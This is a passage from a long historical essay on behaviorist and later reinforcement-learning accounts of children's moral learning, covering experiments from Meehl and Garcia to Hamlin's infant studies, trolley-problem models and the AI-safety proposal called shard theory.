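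The psychologist Paul Meehl had already proposed a solution in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He imagines a scientist from Mars watching a rat that turns right more and more often in a T-shaped maze. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these things separately, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter most when the rat hasn't eaten for a while. The Martian then gives other rats seeds for pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and they do these things more often too.

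Meehl's "Weak Law of Effect" is the claim that anything that reinforces one act will also reinforce every other act the animal can learn. It would be false if, for example, seeds strengthened a rat's right turns but not its chain pulling, even though rats can learn to pull chains for water. His "Strong Law" adds that animals never learn without such a reinforcer. Meehl called this addition a rash leap.

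Experimenters have since found evidence against the law of effect as usually understood, which would be impossible if it were true by definition. Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* describes rats that could hold down either of two levers to receive pleasant brain stimulation. Without warning, Gallistel and his colleagues changed how often each lever delivered it. If rewards strengthen behavior little by little, the rats should have shifted gradually toward the better lever. Instead, they often settled into a new pattern within five rounds of visits to the levers, and sometimes within one. Gallistel concluded that they were tracking the rewards from each lever and dividing their time by a fixed rule.

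Psychologists can apply Meehl's test to children. Suppose a lonely girl keeps grabbing a lamp, and they suspect that her father's scolding reinforces this by giving her attention. They could ask him to pay attention to her whenever she stacks blocks, and see whether she stacks them more often. If she does, they have used the explanation to predict something they couldn't have learned just from watching her grab the lamp.

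It is much harder to test the claim that she leaves the fire engine alone because she silently tells herself "good girl." Nobody can arrange for that remark to follow some other act. Meehl answered the logical objection, but Chomsky's complaint still applies to much of what behaviorists wrote about conscience, because the reinforcers they proposed were often private or far in the past.

Chomsky also argued that animals and people learn without rewards. In an experiment by Blodgett, rats explored a maze without food. When food appeared, they made far fewer errors than rats new to the maze. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a look out of a window. Hull's followers could explain these results only by adding drives to explore or to satisfy curiosity. The objection was weaker against Skinner, because he had never defined reinforcement as the reduction of a drive.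 The behaviorist Kenneth MacCorquodale pointed this out in a 1970 defense of Skinner's book.

### Pigs, raccoons and sweet water

In 1956 Gregory Kimble wrote that "just about any activity of which the organism is capable can be conditioned" to any stimulus it can perceive (quoted in a textbook by Myers). Keller and Marian Breland had good reason to agree. They had studied with Skinner, then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television.

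But some of the Brelands' animals stopped doing what they had learned. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a pig that earned food by carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank. At first it worked quickly. Over several weeks it began to drop the coins, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon with two coins to deposit rubbed them together for minutes instead of letting go.

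The pig and the raccoon were treating the coins as their species treat food, even though this only delayed their meals. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift." Meehl had anticipated something similar when he doubted that anyone could teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it there. He thought psychologists could list such cases as exceptions, while the Brelands thought the theory itself needed revision. They went on defending conditioning as a practical technique, but according to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, many behavior analysts, and at first Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

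In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found limits on conditioning in laboratory rats. The rats licked a spout that gave sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste, while those that had been shocked avoided water that came with the light and noise, so neither cue was simply easier to learn about than the other.

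Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the Garcia-Koelling paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. Domjan (2015) explains one weakness in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. The experiment had no control groups, so illness might have made rats wary of tastes in general. He and Van Miller later gave rats both illness and shock on different days, but paired only one of them with the taste or the light. The rats still learned selectively after a single pairing.

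Rats also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later, contrary to the rule that consequences must come quickly. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over such long delays in other situations, so the finding gives little reason to think that punishing a child hours after misbehavior would work.

In 1970, Martin Seligman tried to build a general theory from such findings. He proposed that evolution has prepared animals to make some associations easily and left them poorly equipped to make others. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls eating steak with béarnaise sauce and vomiting about six hours later. The sauce, but not the steak, tasted foul to him for years, even though he soon learned that he had probably had stomach flu.

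Psychologists still disagree about how much this explains in people. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) proposed that people have an evolved fear system that responds automatically to certain ancient dangers. If so, fear of snakes and spiders should be slow to fade. In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed experiments that conditioned people to fear pictures, and only about a third of the experiments found that it was. Del Giudice has reanalyzed that evidence in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness and resistance to extinction*. The review had only counted how many experiments got a statistically significant result, and small experiments can easily miss a real effect.

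Behaviorists replied that they had never denied heredity. Skinner had discussed the evolution of reflexes and the survival value of reinforcement in his 1953 book, as the B. F. Skinner Foundation points out, and Midgley (1997) places him on the middle ground between nature and nurture. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) revised the theory, proposing that one set of principles governs what an animal does in a situation before any reinforcement, and that reinforcement selects from this behavior, much as natural selection works on variation.

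This is a good answer to the charge that behaviorists ignored biology, but it gives up the generality that Kimble had claimed. Mowrer's theory of conscience assumed that a child learns to fear reaching for a toy the same way a rat learns to fear a compartment. After Garcia's work, psychologists would have to test that assumption in children. Children may also learn some rules, such as not hitting, more readily than others, though none of these experiments tested that.

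### Love and milk

The Yale psychologists had explained a mother's influence partly by her association with food. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) objected that attractions learned through food usually fade once the food stops, while people's affection for their mothers can last a lifetime.

Harlow gave eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each, both warm. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and soft terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Four of the infants got milk only from the cloth mother, and the other four only from the wire mother. The infants fed by the wire mother spent less and less time with her and more with the cloth mother, although they should have grown attached to the wire mother if affection came from feeding. Their preference for the cloth mother lasted through 165 days of testing.

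When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they went to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, they clung to her at first, then explored, returning to her from time to time. When she was absent, they often froze, rocked or screamed. Harlow (1959) added in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that monkeys raised for their first eight months without any mother, real or artificial, later got much less reassurance from a cloth mother.

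Harlow's infant monkeys preferred a soft cloth surrogate mother to a wire one, even when only the wire one fed them. This is strong evidence against the idea that love is a by-product of feeding, at least in monkeys. It doesn't count against reinforcement in general, because softness could be a reinforcer without any connection to food. Harlow noted that Watson had considered love an innate response to touch.

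Harlow's result changes what a theory of conscience has to explain. A child who is attached to her mother for reasons other than food may have her own reasons to care what her mother thinks, and a parent's approval may be effective even if it has never been paired with meals. But Harlow did not study whether affection improves the behavior of monkeys or children.

### Explaining the harm

Sears and his colleagues had expected withdrawal of love to produce a conscience. In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared it with induction, which for Hoffman meant explaining an act's effect on others, and with power assertion, which includes physical punishment, threats and taking away privileges. They asked seventh-graders in the Detroit area, and many of the children's parents, how the parents usually responded to misbehavior. They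 measured conscience in several ways, such as how much guilt the children attributed to characters in unfinished stories and which children their classmates considered thoughtful of others.

Among middle-class children, those whose mothers relied on power assertion tended to do worse on most of the measures, and those whose mothers used induction tended to do better. Withdrawal of love made little consistent difference. Few clear relationships appeared for fathers' discipline or in working-class families, so the findings do not support a general law about parents.

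Hoffman thought that any discipline upsets a child a little and gets her attention. A threat then makes her think about what will happen to her. If her father instead says, "You pushed him, and now he's crying," she thinks about the other child, shares some of his distress and realizes that she caused it. Hoffman regarded this combination as guilt. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found support for part of this account. Children whose parents used more of this kind of explanation, called induction, also tended to be more helpful, and differences in empathy could statistically explain the connection.

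A behaviorist could reply that the father is punishing the girl with his disapproval and using words to identify what she did wrong. Hoffman also thought parents need to apply some pressure to make children listen. But he believed another child's crying could trouble her even if nobody had ever punished her for causing it. Aronfreed had tried to explain sympathy by conditioning, but Hoffman thought children are born with some capacity for it.

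Both explanations assume that the discipline affects the child. In 1968 Richard Bell pointed out that most of the correlations in this research could equally come from children's effects on their parents. For example, a mother can explain things to a son who listens, but may end up shouting at one who runs off laughing. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney tested this by having mothers play and work with their own sons and with other women's sons. Some of the boys had serious behavior problems. All the mothers, including those whose own sons were well behaved, were more negative and made more demands with the difficult boys.

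Experiments can avoid this problem. Parke chose which boys would hear a reason for not touching the forbidden toys, and those boys touched them less. But the reason was that the toys might break, which is different from pointing out that another child is crying. The evidence that explanations help children keep a rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that induction in particular builds a conscience.

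### Rewards that backfire

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a case in which a reward did harm. This challenged the view that parents can produce good conduct by rewarding it, which implies that a reward should at worst do nothing. The researchers chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold seal and a ribbon, for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and gave the rest nothing.

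One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during free play and offered no reward. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 percent for those who had received one as a surprise and 16.7 percent for those who had received none. Since only the promise made a difference, Lepper and his colleagues suggested that these children had come to see drawing as something they did to get a prize.

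Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found a similar effect on helping in 2008. Their 20-month-old children picked up things that an adult had dropped and couldn't reach. The adult gave some of the children a small toy for helping, praised others, and did neither for the rest. Once the adult stopped giving rewards, the children who had received toys helped about 53 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who had been praised and 89 percent for those who had received nothing. The groups were small, but the last figure is the more troublesome one for a reinforcement account. These toddlers kept helping a stranger who never rewarded or thanked them, so a behaviorist would have to say that they had learned to help at home.

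Threats can have a similar effect. The children in Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment left the forbidden toy alone whether the threat was mild or severe, but 8 of the 22 liked the toy less after the mild threat, while none did after the severe one. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman forbade boys to play with an attractive robot and gave them another chance several weeks later, with a different experimenter who did not mention the rule. Two-thirds of those who had heard a severe threat now played with it, compared with 29 percent of those who had heard a mild one. Perhaps boys who had resisted with little reason to be afraid decided that they didn't much want the robot, or that playing with it was wrong.

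Behaviorists had several replies to the experiments on rewards. Steven Reiss and Leonard Sushinsky objected in 1975 that Lepper's group had given one certificate once and had never shown that it reinforced drawing, so by the behaviorists' own definition it might not have been a reinforcer. It was also well known that rats switched from a large reward to a small one may work less, for a time, than rats that have only ever had the small one. Children who expected a toy and got nothing might be reacting the same way.

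By the 1990s there were enough experiments for each side to pool the results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who were sympathetic to behaviorism, concluded in 1994 that rewards do little harm overall. But Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analyzed 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that tangible rewards usually reduce interest, especially in children. Part of the dispute was about whether to average dull tasks together with interesting ones. If a reward raises interest in dull tasks and lowers it in interesting ones, the average may show almost no effect.

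In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated tasks people enjoy from tasks they don't. They agreed that promising a prize just for doing something enjoyable can reduce people's interest in it, but they still found that many rewards for doing well did no harm. Both sides thought surprise rewards were harmless, and neither found that praise generally reduces interest. So the evidence supports a warning against promising a child a prize for sharing when she already likes to share. It gives parents little reason to avoid thanking her or rewarding her for a chore she hates.

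### Refutation and changing interests

Harlow's experiments with monkeys and Garcia's with rats refuted specific claims, but behaviorists could give those up and still hold that consequences shape behavior. In 1978 Meehl argued that psychological theories tend to disappear because researchers lose interest in them, and rarely because they are refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to behaviorism, and also argues that the deepest reason for the decline was behaviorists' refusal to explain behavior by how people represent their surroundings. Between about 1960 and 1985, the new field of cognitive science made such explanations respectable, partly because computers showed that a machine could store information and follow rules. Psychologists who wanted to know why a child calls John naughtier than Henry could now study how the child remembers and interprets the story.

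Changes in the profession did not always follow the evidence. Seligman thought his attack on general laws of learning had failed, although other psychologists cited it more than 300 times. He had hoped researchers would start comparing how different species learn, but they mostly kept looking for similarities. Behavior analysts, meanwhile, were still expanding their field, and founded a journal for laboratory research in 1958 and another for practical applications in 1968. Behaviorism was losing its place as a general theory of the mind while more people were using its methods.

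### What parents and therapists kept

Reinforcement methods are still common. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Skinner (1990) listed behavior therapy, help for autistic people and programmed instruction among the uses of his work. By then, many behavior therapists had also begun to work with their clients' beliefs, which Skinner's theory did not encourage.

The best-tested use of reinforcement with children is behavioral parent training, which Gerald Patterson and others developed from the 1960s onward. Patterson observed that parents and children often train each other to behave badly. Suppose a mother tells her son to turn off the television, he screams, and she gives up. Her giving up reinforces his screaming, and the sudden quiet reinforces her giving up. Trainers teach parents to give clear instructions, praise the child when he cooperates, and follow misbehavior with a mild and predictable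 consequence, such as a few minutes in time-out. Many programs also teach parents to play with the child and let him take the lead.

Patty Leijten and colleagues combined more than 150 randomized trials of parenting programs in a 2019 meta-analysis. The programs reduced disruptive behavior, and those that taught praise and natural or logical consequences tended to work better. Because the trials were randomized, the results are not open to Bell's objection, and they are good evidence that changing how parents respond can change how children behave.

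Trials of parent-training courses are much weaker evidence about conscience than about behavior, because most measure tantrums, defiance and aggression, often by asking the parents who took the course, and seldom test what a child does alone. A boy who has stopped hitting his sister may have come to think that hitting is wrong, or he may have learned that he now has to sit on a chair for five minutes if he does it.

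## The return of reinforcement in models of moral learning, 1983–2026

Kohlberg thought that young children do not distinguish what is wrong from what adults punish. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), his former student Turiel argued that even preschoolers distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventions, which are a group's agreed ways of doing things. He and his colleagues asked children whether they could leave the rug at story time if the teacher had no rule against it, and most said yes. When asked the same about hitting, most said it would still be wrong. Turiel's view that children think about morality and convention separately is called domain theory.

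If "bad" meant only "what adults scold," children should treat moral and conventional rules alike. A behaviorist can answer that breaking them has different consequences, since a child who gets hit cries and nobody cries when a boy leaves the rug. Turiel and Larry Nucci had observed in preschools that other children objected to hitting but mostly left it to teachers to enforce conventions. A child could learn a good deal from this difference, but she could not learn from how often each act had been punished that a teacher's permission would remove the scolding and not the crying. She would still have to work that out.

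### Helpers and hinderers

Other psychologists looked for moral preferences in babies too young to have been disciplined much. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Most of the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that the ability to evaluate others is innate.

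*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed that association, the kind of learning Watson emphasized, could explain babies' preferences between the helper and the hinderer. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, and collided with the hinderer on the way up. Babies who enjoy bouncing and dislike collisions might have come to like or dislike the character paired with each event. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked toward the top of the hill, and concluded that the social cue mattered.

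But investigators have had trouble repeating the original result. Heyes (2019) reported in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that other researchers had found the preference in only 37 percent of their experiments. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies project then tested hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, its report, found no preference for the helper on the hill and concluded that the effect is weaker than investigators had estimated, develops later or does not exist.

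Infants may still show some preference for helpers in other procedures. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that analyses that pool all the experiments, including the failures, still find a preference. In their own study, 11-month-olds watched videos in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away, and the infants looked longer at the helper. When a puppet acted out of character once in five times, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. This is a modest ability, and an 11-month-old has had plenty of time to learn. The infant studies therefore give less support to innate morality than they seemed to in 2007, though they don't show that reinforcement produces whatever preference there is.

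### Learning from surprise

Meanwhile, the law of effect had returned as arithmetic. Reinforcement learning, the computational study of learning from a numerical reward signal, often uses a rule like this:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value a learner currently gives to an act, and r is the reward that follows. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. The learner adds a fraction α of this error to V, and α sets how fast it learns.

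Suppose a girl who has never shared a toy begins to share, and her mother smiles each time. If we count a smile as a reward of 1 and set α at 0.2, the value of sharing rises like this:

| Time she shares | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

Each smile raises the value less than the one before because the girl increasingly expects it. If her mother then stops smiling, r becomes 0 and the value falls to about 0.39 and then 0.31, a decline called extinction.

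The rule also helps explain which act a smile will strengthen when the girl happens to hum while leaving the lamp alone. If she already expects a smile for leaving the lamp alone, the smile produces no prediction error, so it does not strengthen the humming. This works only after she has left the lamp alone without humming on some occasions.

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) explains why neuroscientists took such rules seriously. In experiments with monkeys, certain neurons that release dopamine fired when the animals got juice. Once a picture reliably came before the juice, the neurons fired at the picture and no longer at the juice. They seemed to signal the error in the monkey's prediction, and the picture had begun to work as a reward.

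A more general version of the rule lets value pass backward along a chain of acts. The learner counts the value of the next step as part of the reward for the current one, so if handing over a toy is valuable, fetching the toy becomes valuable too. This quantifies secondary reinforcement and explains how an animal can learn an act whose reward comes several steps later. It does little to explain how a child could learn from being punished at six o'clock for breaking a lamp at noon, because no regular series of steps connects the two.

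### Habits and plans

A learner that uses only these stored values is "model-free." It can prefer one act to another without predicting the outcome of either. A "model-based" learner represents which acts lead to which outcomes and chooses by comparing the outcomes. This kind of planning is more flexible, but the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to search.

Experimenters can tell the two kinds of learning apart by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, remove the rat, feed it until it loses interest in the food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat still presses, as if pressing itself had value. Under others it stops, which requires it to have connected the lever with the food. Rats apparently learn in both ways. Thorndike's automatic bond between situation and response is a fair description of the first but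 leaves out the second.

The girl in the playroom has been scolded for touching things that adults point at. If the man comes back and tells her she can play with the fire engine, a purely model-free learner might still hesitate, unless past permissions had taught it otherwise. A child who understands that she got in trouble because the man objected could start playing at once. Turiel's questions about rules require the same kind of understanding.

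### Pushing and flipping a switch

Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett separately used this distinction in 2013 to explain a puzzle about adults' moral judgments. When a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, most people think it is acceptable to flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Far fewer think it is acceptable to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five.

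A model-based comparison of outcomes favors saving the five each time. But pushing someone, unlike flipping a switch, has a negative value learned in childhood, as Crockett (2013) explains in *Models of morality*. Young children learn that hitting and pushing bring punishment and other children's distress, and adults warn them about the consequences. Crockett added a third influence, a reflex to hold back when something bad is expected, and compared the three to experts who each vote for an action.

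On this account, a child's early lessons can still affect her judgment when she knows that the usual consequences don't apply. Cushman cites an experiment in which volunteers performed pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter or hitting a pipe hidden under a trouser leg. They knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar but harmless movements themselves. In another study, people who said they would be upset by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Distress at seeing injuries predicted these judgments weakly at best.

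The two theorists differed over why people judge it worse to drop the man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path than to divert the trolley toward him, even though both require only flipping a switch. Cushman suggested that choosing a goal can itself have a learned value. On his account, the trapdoor plan includes the goal of harming someone, which has usually turned out badly when adopted, while the side-track plan includes only the goal of diverting a trolley.

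Crockett's explanation was that people reflexively stop thinking along a path when they reach something awful. Suppose each life counts for one point, so both plans are worth 5 − 1 = 4. In the side-track case, the death is on a separate path from the rescue, so someone who ignores that path still counts the five survivors and gets 5. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because of the death, so someone who stops thinking at the death never counts them and, in the extreme case, gets 0.

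Both explanations are ingenious, but neither theorist had measured how often anyone had been punished for pushing. Ayars (2016) objected that the theory most needs evidence that people with different histories of reinforcement make different moral judgments, and that there was little of it. Ayars also pointed out that people learn to avoid many acts without thinking them wrong. Watson's babies, for example, learned to keep their hands away from a candle, but presumably didn't think it was wrong to touch it.

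Cushman acknowledged other limits. Aversion to sex between siblings seems to have an innate basis, and people often learn rules such as a ban on pork through words and apply them deliberately. He suggested that model-free learning might still affect when a person brings a rule to mind, if doing so has worked well before. This is close to Skinner's view that conditioning shapes thoughts as it does other behavior, although Skinner would not have accepted the model of the world that Cushman's account also includes.

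### Praise as a message

These theories treat a parent's smile or scolding as a reward or punishment like any other. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether adults teach as if that were true. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house, and could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

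Most trainers rewarded steps along the path, which lets the dog collect rewards without finishing. Suppose going into the house earns 1 point and ends the day, each step forward earns half a point, and stepping back loses no points. A dog beside the door can step back and then forward again for another half point. After three rounds it has earned more than it would have for entering the house, and it can still go in. A dog that only wants points has no reason to hurry. The trainer could prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

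Of 39 trainers, 36 gave feedback that would have rewarded a dog for going in circles, even by their own estimates of what dogs like. In a later experiment, the dog's performance improved on a fixed schedule. Trainers gradually reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps, but they were still giving some after the dog had completed the route perfectly for seven days.

Ho and colleagues then had people train two kinds of learning program. One kind was designed to maximize its rewards. The other treated each response as evidence of what the trainer wanted, and inferred the route that best explained all the responses. Both learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to go into the house. Trainers did not cut back their rewards when a dog was exploiting them, and the programs that were better at finding rewards were generally harder to teach. The pattern was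 the same when trainers used praise to teach a cartoon four-year-old to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

The trainers were adults recruited online, and their pupils had no wishes of their own, whereas a real child would get bored with pacing up and down for praise. The experiments also show only how adults teach. Children might treat praise as information about what their parents want, or only as something to get more of. But if parents praise children as these adults praised their pupils, children who treat praise as information will learn more from it. Bandura had made a similar point about a mother's smile, but he had no example in which simply maximizing the smiles would lead the child astray.

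### Does a child have to understand the message?

Ho, Cushman and two colleagues argued in 2017 that much of early moral learning relies on such interpretation. They gave the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she cared only about his reactions, they wrote, she would have no reason to share once he left.

Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, replied that rats and pigeons, which probably interpret nothing, often keep doing something after an experimenter stops rewarding it. They persist longer when the rewards were occasional, as a father's approval is when he is there for only some of his daughter's games. Her playmates' eager faces may also have become rewarding through association with his approval, and other adults will praise her too.

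The first argument is weaker than it looks. Occasional reward makes an act persist partly because the animal can't tell when a reward will come, but the girl can tell by whether her father is there. The playmates and other adults are a better answer, because they are there when he isn't. Heyes also conceded that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general norm of sharing.

Her larger complaint was that psychologists call an ability innate just because it appears early. Newborns cry when they hear crying, perhaps because they have learned to associate the sound with their own distress rather than because sympathy is inborn. They cry more at recordings of themselves than at recordings of other newborns. In one experiment, adults became more likely to grimace at a smile after only 16 trials of grimacing while they saw smiles or smiling while they saw grimaces.

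Heyes wanted investigators to test both innate and learned explanations. If an ability is innate, it should vary with children's genes and not with their experience, and their surroundings should contain too little information for them to have learned it. Investigators should also test planning against simpler learning at each age, since evidence that six-year-olds plan doesn't show that toddlers do. These tests require finding out what children see and hear. She praised a study in which parents talked about a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were equally likely to say that characters should help members of their own group and outsiders, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members should be helped. Children could pick up a moral distinction from such conversations without anyone meaning to teach it, and a study of rewards alone would miss it.

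### What counts as reward

The new models keep behaviorism's central idea that consequences change what a learner does later, and they apply the same principles to rats and children. They also keep extinction, secondary reinforcement and, because the value of an act depends on the situation, stimulus control. But they explain behavior by values inside the learner and, in model-based learning, by an internal map of the world. Skinner and Hull did without such maps, though their contemporary Edward Tolman, also a behaviorist, argued that rats form them when they learn a maze. In the new models, children can also learn by watching others and from what adults tell them. Most researchers who use the models accept that some aversions are innate, and few expect one kind of learning to explain all of morality. Shard theory would later draw on the same research.

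Like earlier behaviorist accounts, the models don't explain what makes something a reinforcer. The rule for updating V uses r but doesn't specify where it comes from. We counted the mother's smile as 1 without explaining why a smile is rewarding. In the symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) considered two usual answers. If reward is an innate signal, set off by things such as food and injury, then people care about their children or about the truth only as a means to more of that signal. If reward is reaching the goals people have acquired, the theory still has to explain how they acquired those goals, which is what learning was supposed to explain.

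de Font-Reaulx proposed that reward signals are evidence of what is valuable, much as an image on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. Someone who wants a donut and then reads how many calories it has may want it less, although it would taste the same. Skinner had written that good things are positive reinforcers. On de Font-Reaulx's view, a girl whose friends praise her for excluding a classmate has received evidence that excluding people is good, and she can decide that the evidence is misleading. The proposal is a philosophical theory without an experiment behind it, and it leaves open how a child learns which praise to distrust.

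## Shard theory and the charge that it reinvents behaviorism, 2022–2026

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner study how to make AI systems safe. Programmers train many of these systems with reward but can't reliably predict what a system will end up pursuing. People also learn partly from reward, so Pope and Turner asked how a baby with a few simple inborn rewards grows into an adult who cares about friends and strangers. They published their answer, shard theory, in September 2022 as *The Shard Theory of Human Values*.

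### Three assumptions about the brain

Shard theory first assumes that a child learns most of what her cortex does. Her genes set up its general layout and its way of learning, but they can't directly attach feelings to an idea such as "lying," because where that idea will form in her brain isn't fixed in advance. Pope said in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behavior. Some critics doubt the assumption that most of this is learned, partly because attitudes are heritable.

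The second assumption is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns about the world by correcting its mistakes. The third is that simple inborn circuits release a reward signal in response to things such as sugar. Through credit assignment, the brain then determines which earlier computations the reward will strengthen, making them more likely to recur in similar situations. Pope thinks that prediction provides most of a person's mental abilities and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement steers them.

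"Reward" here means a signal inside the brain. Juice and a mother's smile are events that can set it off.

### From reflex to planning

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to want juice. At first she has only reflexes and random movements. When some of these happen to bring juice to her mouth, the sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever in her brain helped produce them. Over time she acquires a simple routine of grabbing a juice pouch when one is in front of her.

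This routine is useless when the pouch is behind her. But she has also been learning to predict her surroundings, and she comes to represent the pouch even when she can't see it. If she turns around and gets the juice, the reward strengthens her tendency to turn around when she believes juice is behind her.

Later the child can imagine the results of different plans, such as going to the kitchen, where she remembers seeing juice, or staying with her blocks. The computations that past juice rewards built up now favor the kitchen. Pope and Turner call these computations a juice shard. A shard forms through similar past reinforcement events and influences decisions in certain contexts. They describe shards as "bidding" for plans, but a shard doesn't have to be an agent with thoughts of its own. Other shards, such as one for playing with blocks, may favor a different plan.

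The early steps could come from an operant account of how a child learns to fetch things. The later steps add the planning that Cushman and Crockett called model-based, and let past rewards influence which imagined future a child prefers.

### Why the child wants juice

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the child wants juice itself, not only as a way of getting reward. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby" and "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends." These thoughts are about friends and pizza. A baby who doesn't know that her brain contains reward circuits can't have been thinking about them when she reached for the juice pouch, so the reward strengthens her interest in juice.

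Turner also pointed out that knowing cocaine would be intensely rewarding doesn't compel anyone to take it. Someone who has never tried it has never been reinforced for seeking it, and may avoid it because addiction would interfere with things she already cares about.

Turner allowed that some people do come to want reward for itself. A diner who thinks "This pizza is going to be so rewarding" may have that thought strengthened too. In a footnote, he guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his argument because, if he is right, people's wants are less firmly attached to outside things than the juice example suggests, though he noted that pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

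In 2023 Turner narrowed the argument, adding a note that it concerns model-free "policy gradient" methods, which directly adjust how likely a learner is to act in certain ways. Children probably learn in other ways too, so the argument doesn't establish what they come to want.

### Values that depend on context

Pope and Turner define a value broadly, as a contextual influence on decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke or to meeting the friend. After many such occasions, the person values the friendship.

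Pope and Turner used the same idea to explain why altruism is uneven. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passerby can save a child from drowning in a pond by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would save the child, yet few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that most of our rewards for helping came when we were face to face with someone, perhaps partly because an inborn circuit responds to smiles. Seeing a child in trouble resembles those occasions much more than reading about children dying in another country does, so it more strongly activates what we learned from them.

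This account predicts that a photograph of one of the distant children will increase donations, and that people who have often been thanked for helping by mail will be less affected by distance. The second prediction would be a better test because it depends on people's history of reinforcement, whereas a theory of inborn sympathy would also predict the first.

The definition covers much that we wouldn't ordinarily call a value. A girl's habit of reaching for juice is a contextual influence on her decisions, and so is the fear of being caught that makes another girl leave a toy alone. In the interview, Pope distinguished values from other influences partly by whether people endorse them. Someone may want to remain a good person, but not mind becoming better at one programming language than another. He thought this endorsement comes partly from other people's feedback and partly from learned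 preferences about one's own preferences. This account is closer to what Kohlberg meant by judgment than the broad definition is, but it depends largely on a process that the juice example doesn't describe.

### "Reinventing behaviourism"

In December 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge remarked in a footnote that much of shard theory, and of model-free reinforcement learning in general, seemed to be "people reinventing behaviourism." He joked that this time people were programming agents for which behaviorism was true. He had in mind that behaviorists described animals as doing what had been followed by reward in the past, rather than as trying to maximize reward. Turner described trained machines in the same way.

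Turner replied that behaviorism was wrong and that shard theory was importantly different, though he said he had been reading about behaviorism for only a few minutes. As he understood it, behaviorism held that a person who touches a hot stove becomes less likely to touch stoves. He thought this left out the steps in between, in which the heat sets off a punishment signal and credit assignment then weakens the thoughts and decisions it identifies as responsible. Turner predicted that a person who burned his hand on a stove while somehow convinced that he was getting on a bicycle would become averse to bicycles and not to stoves.

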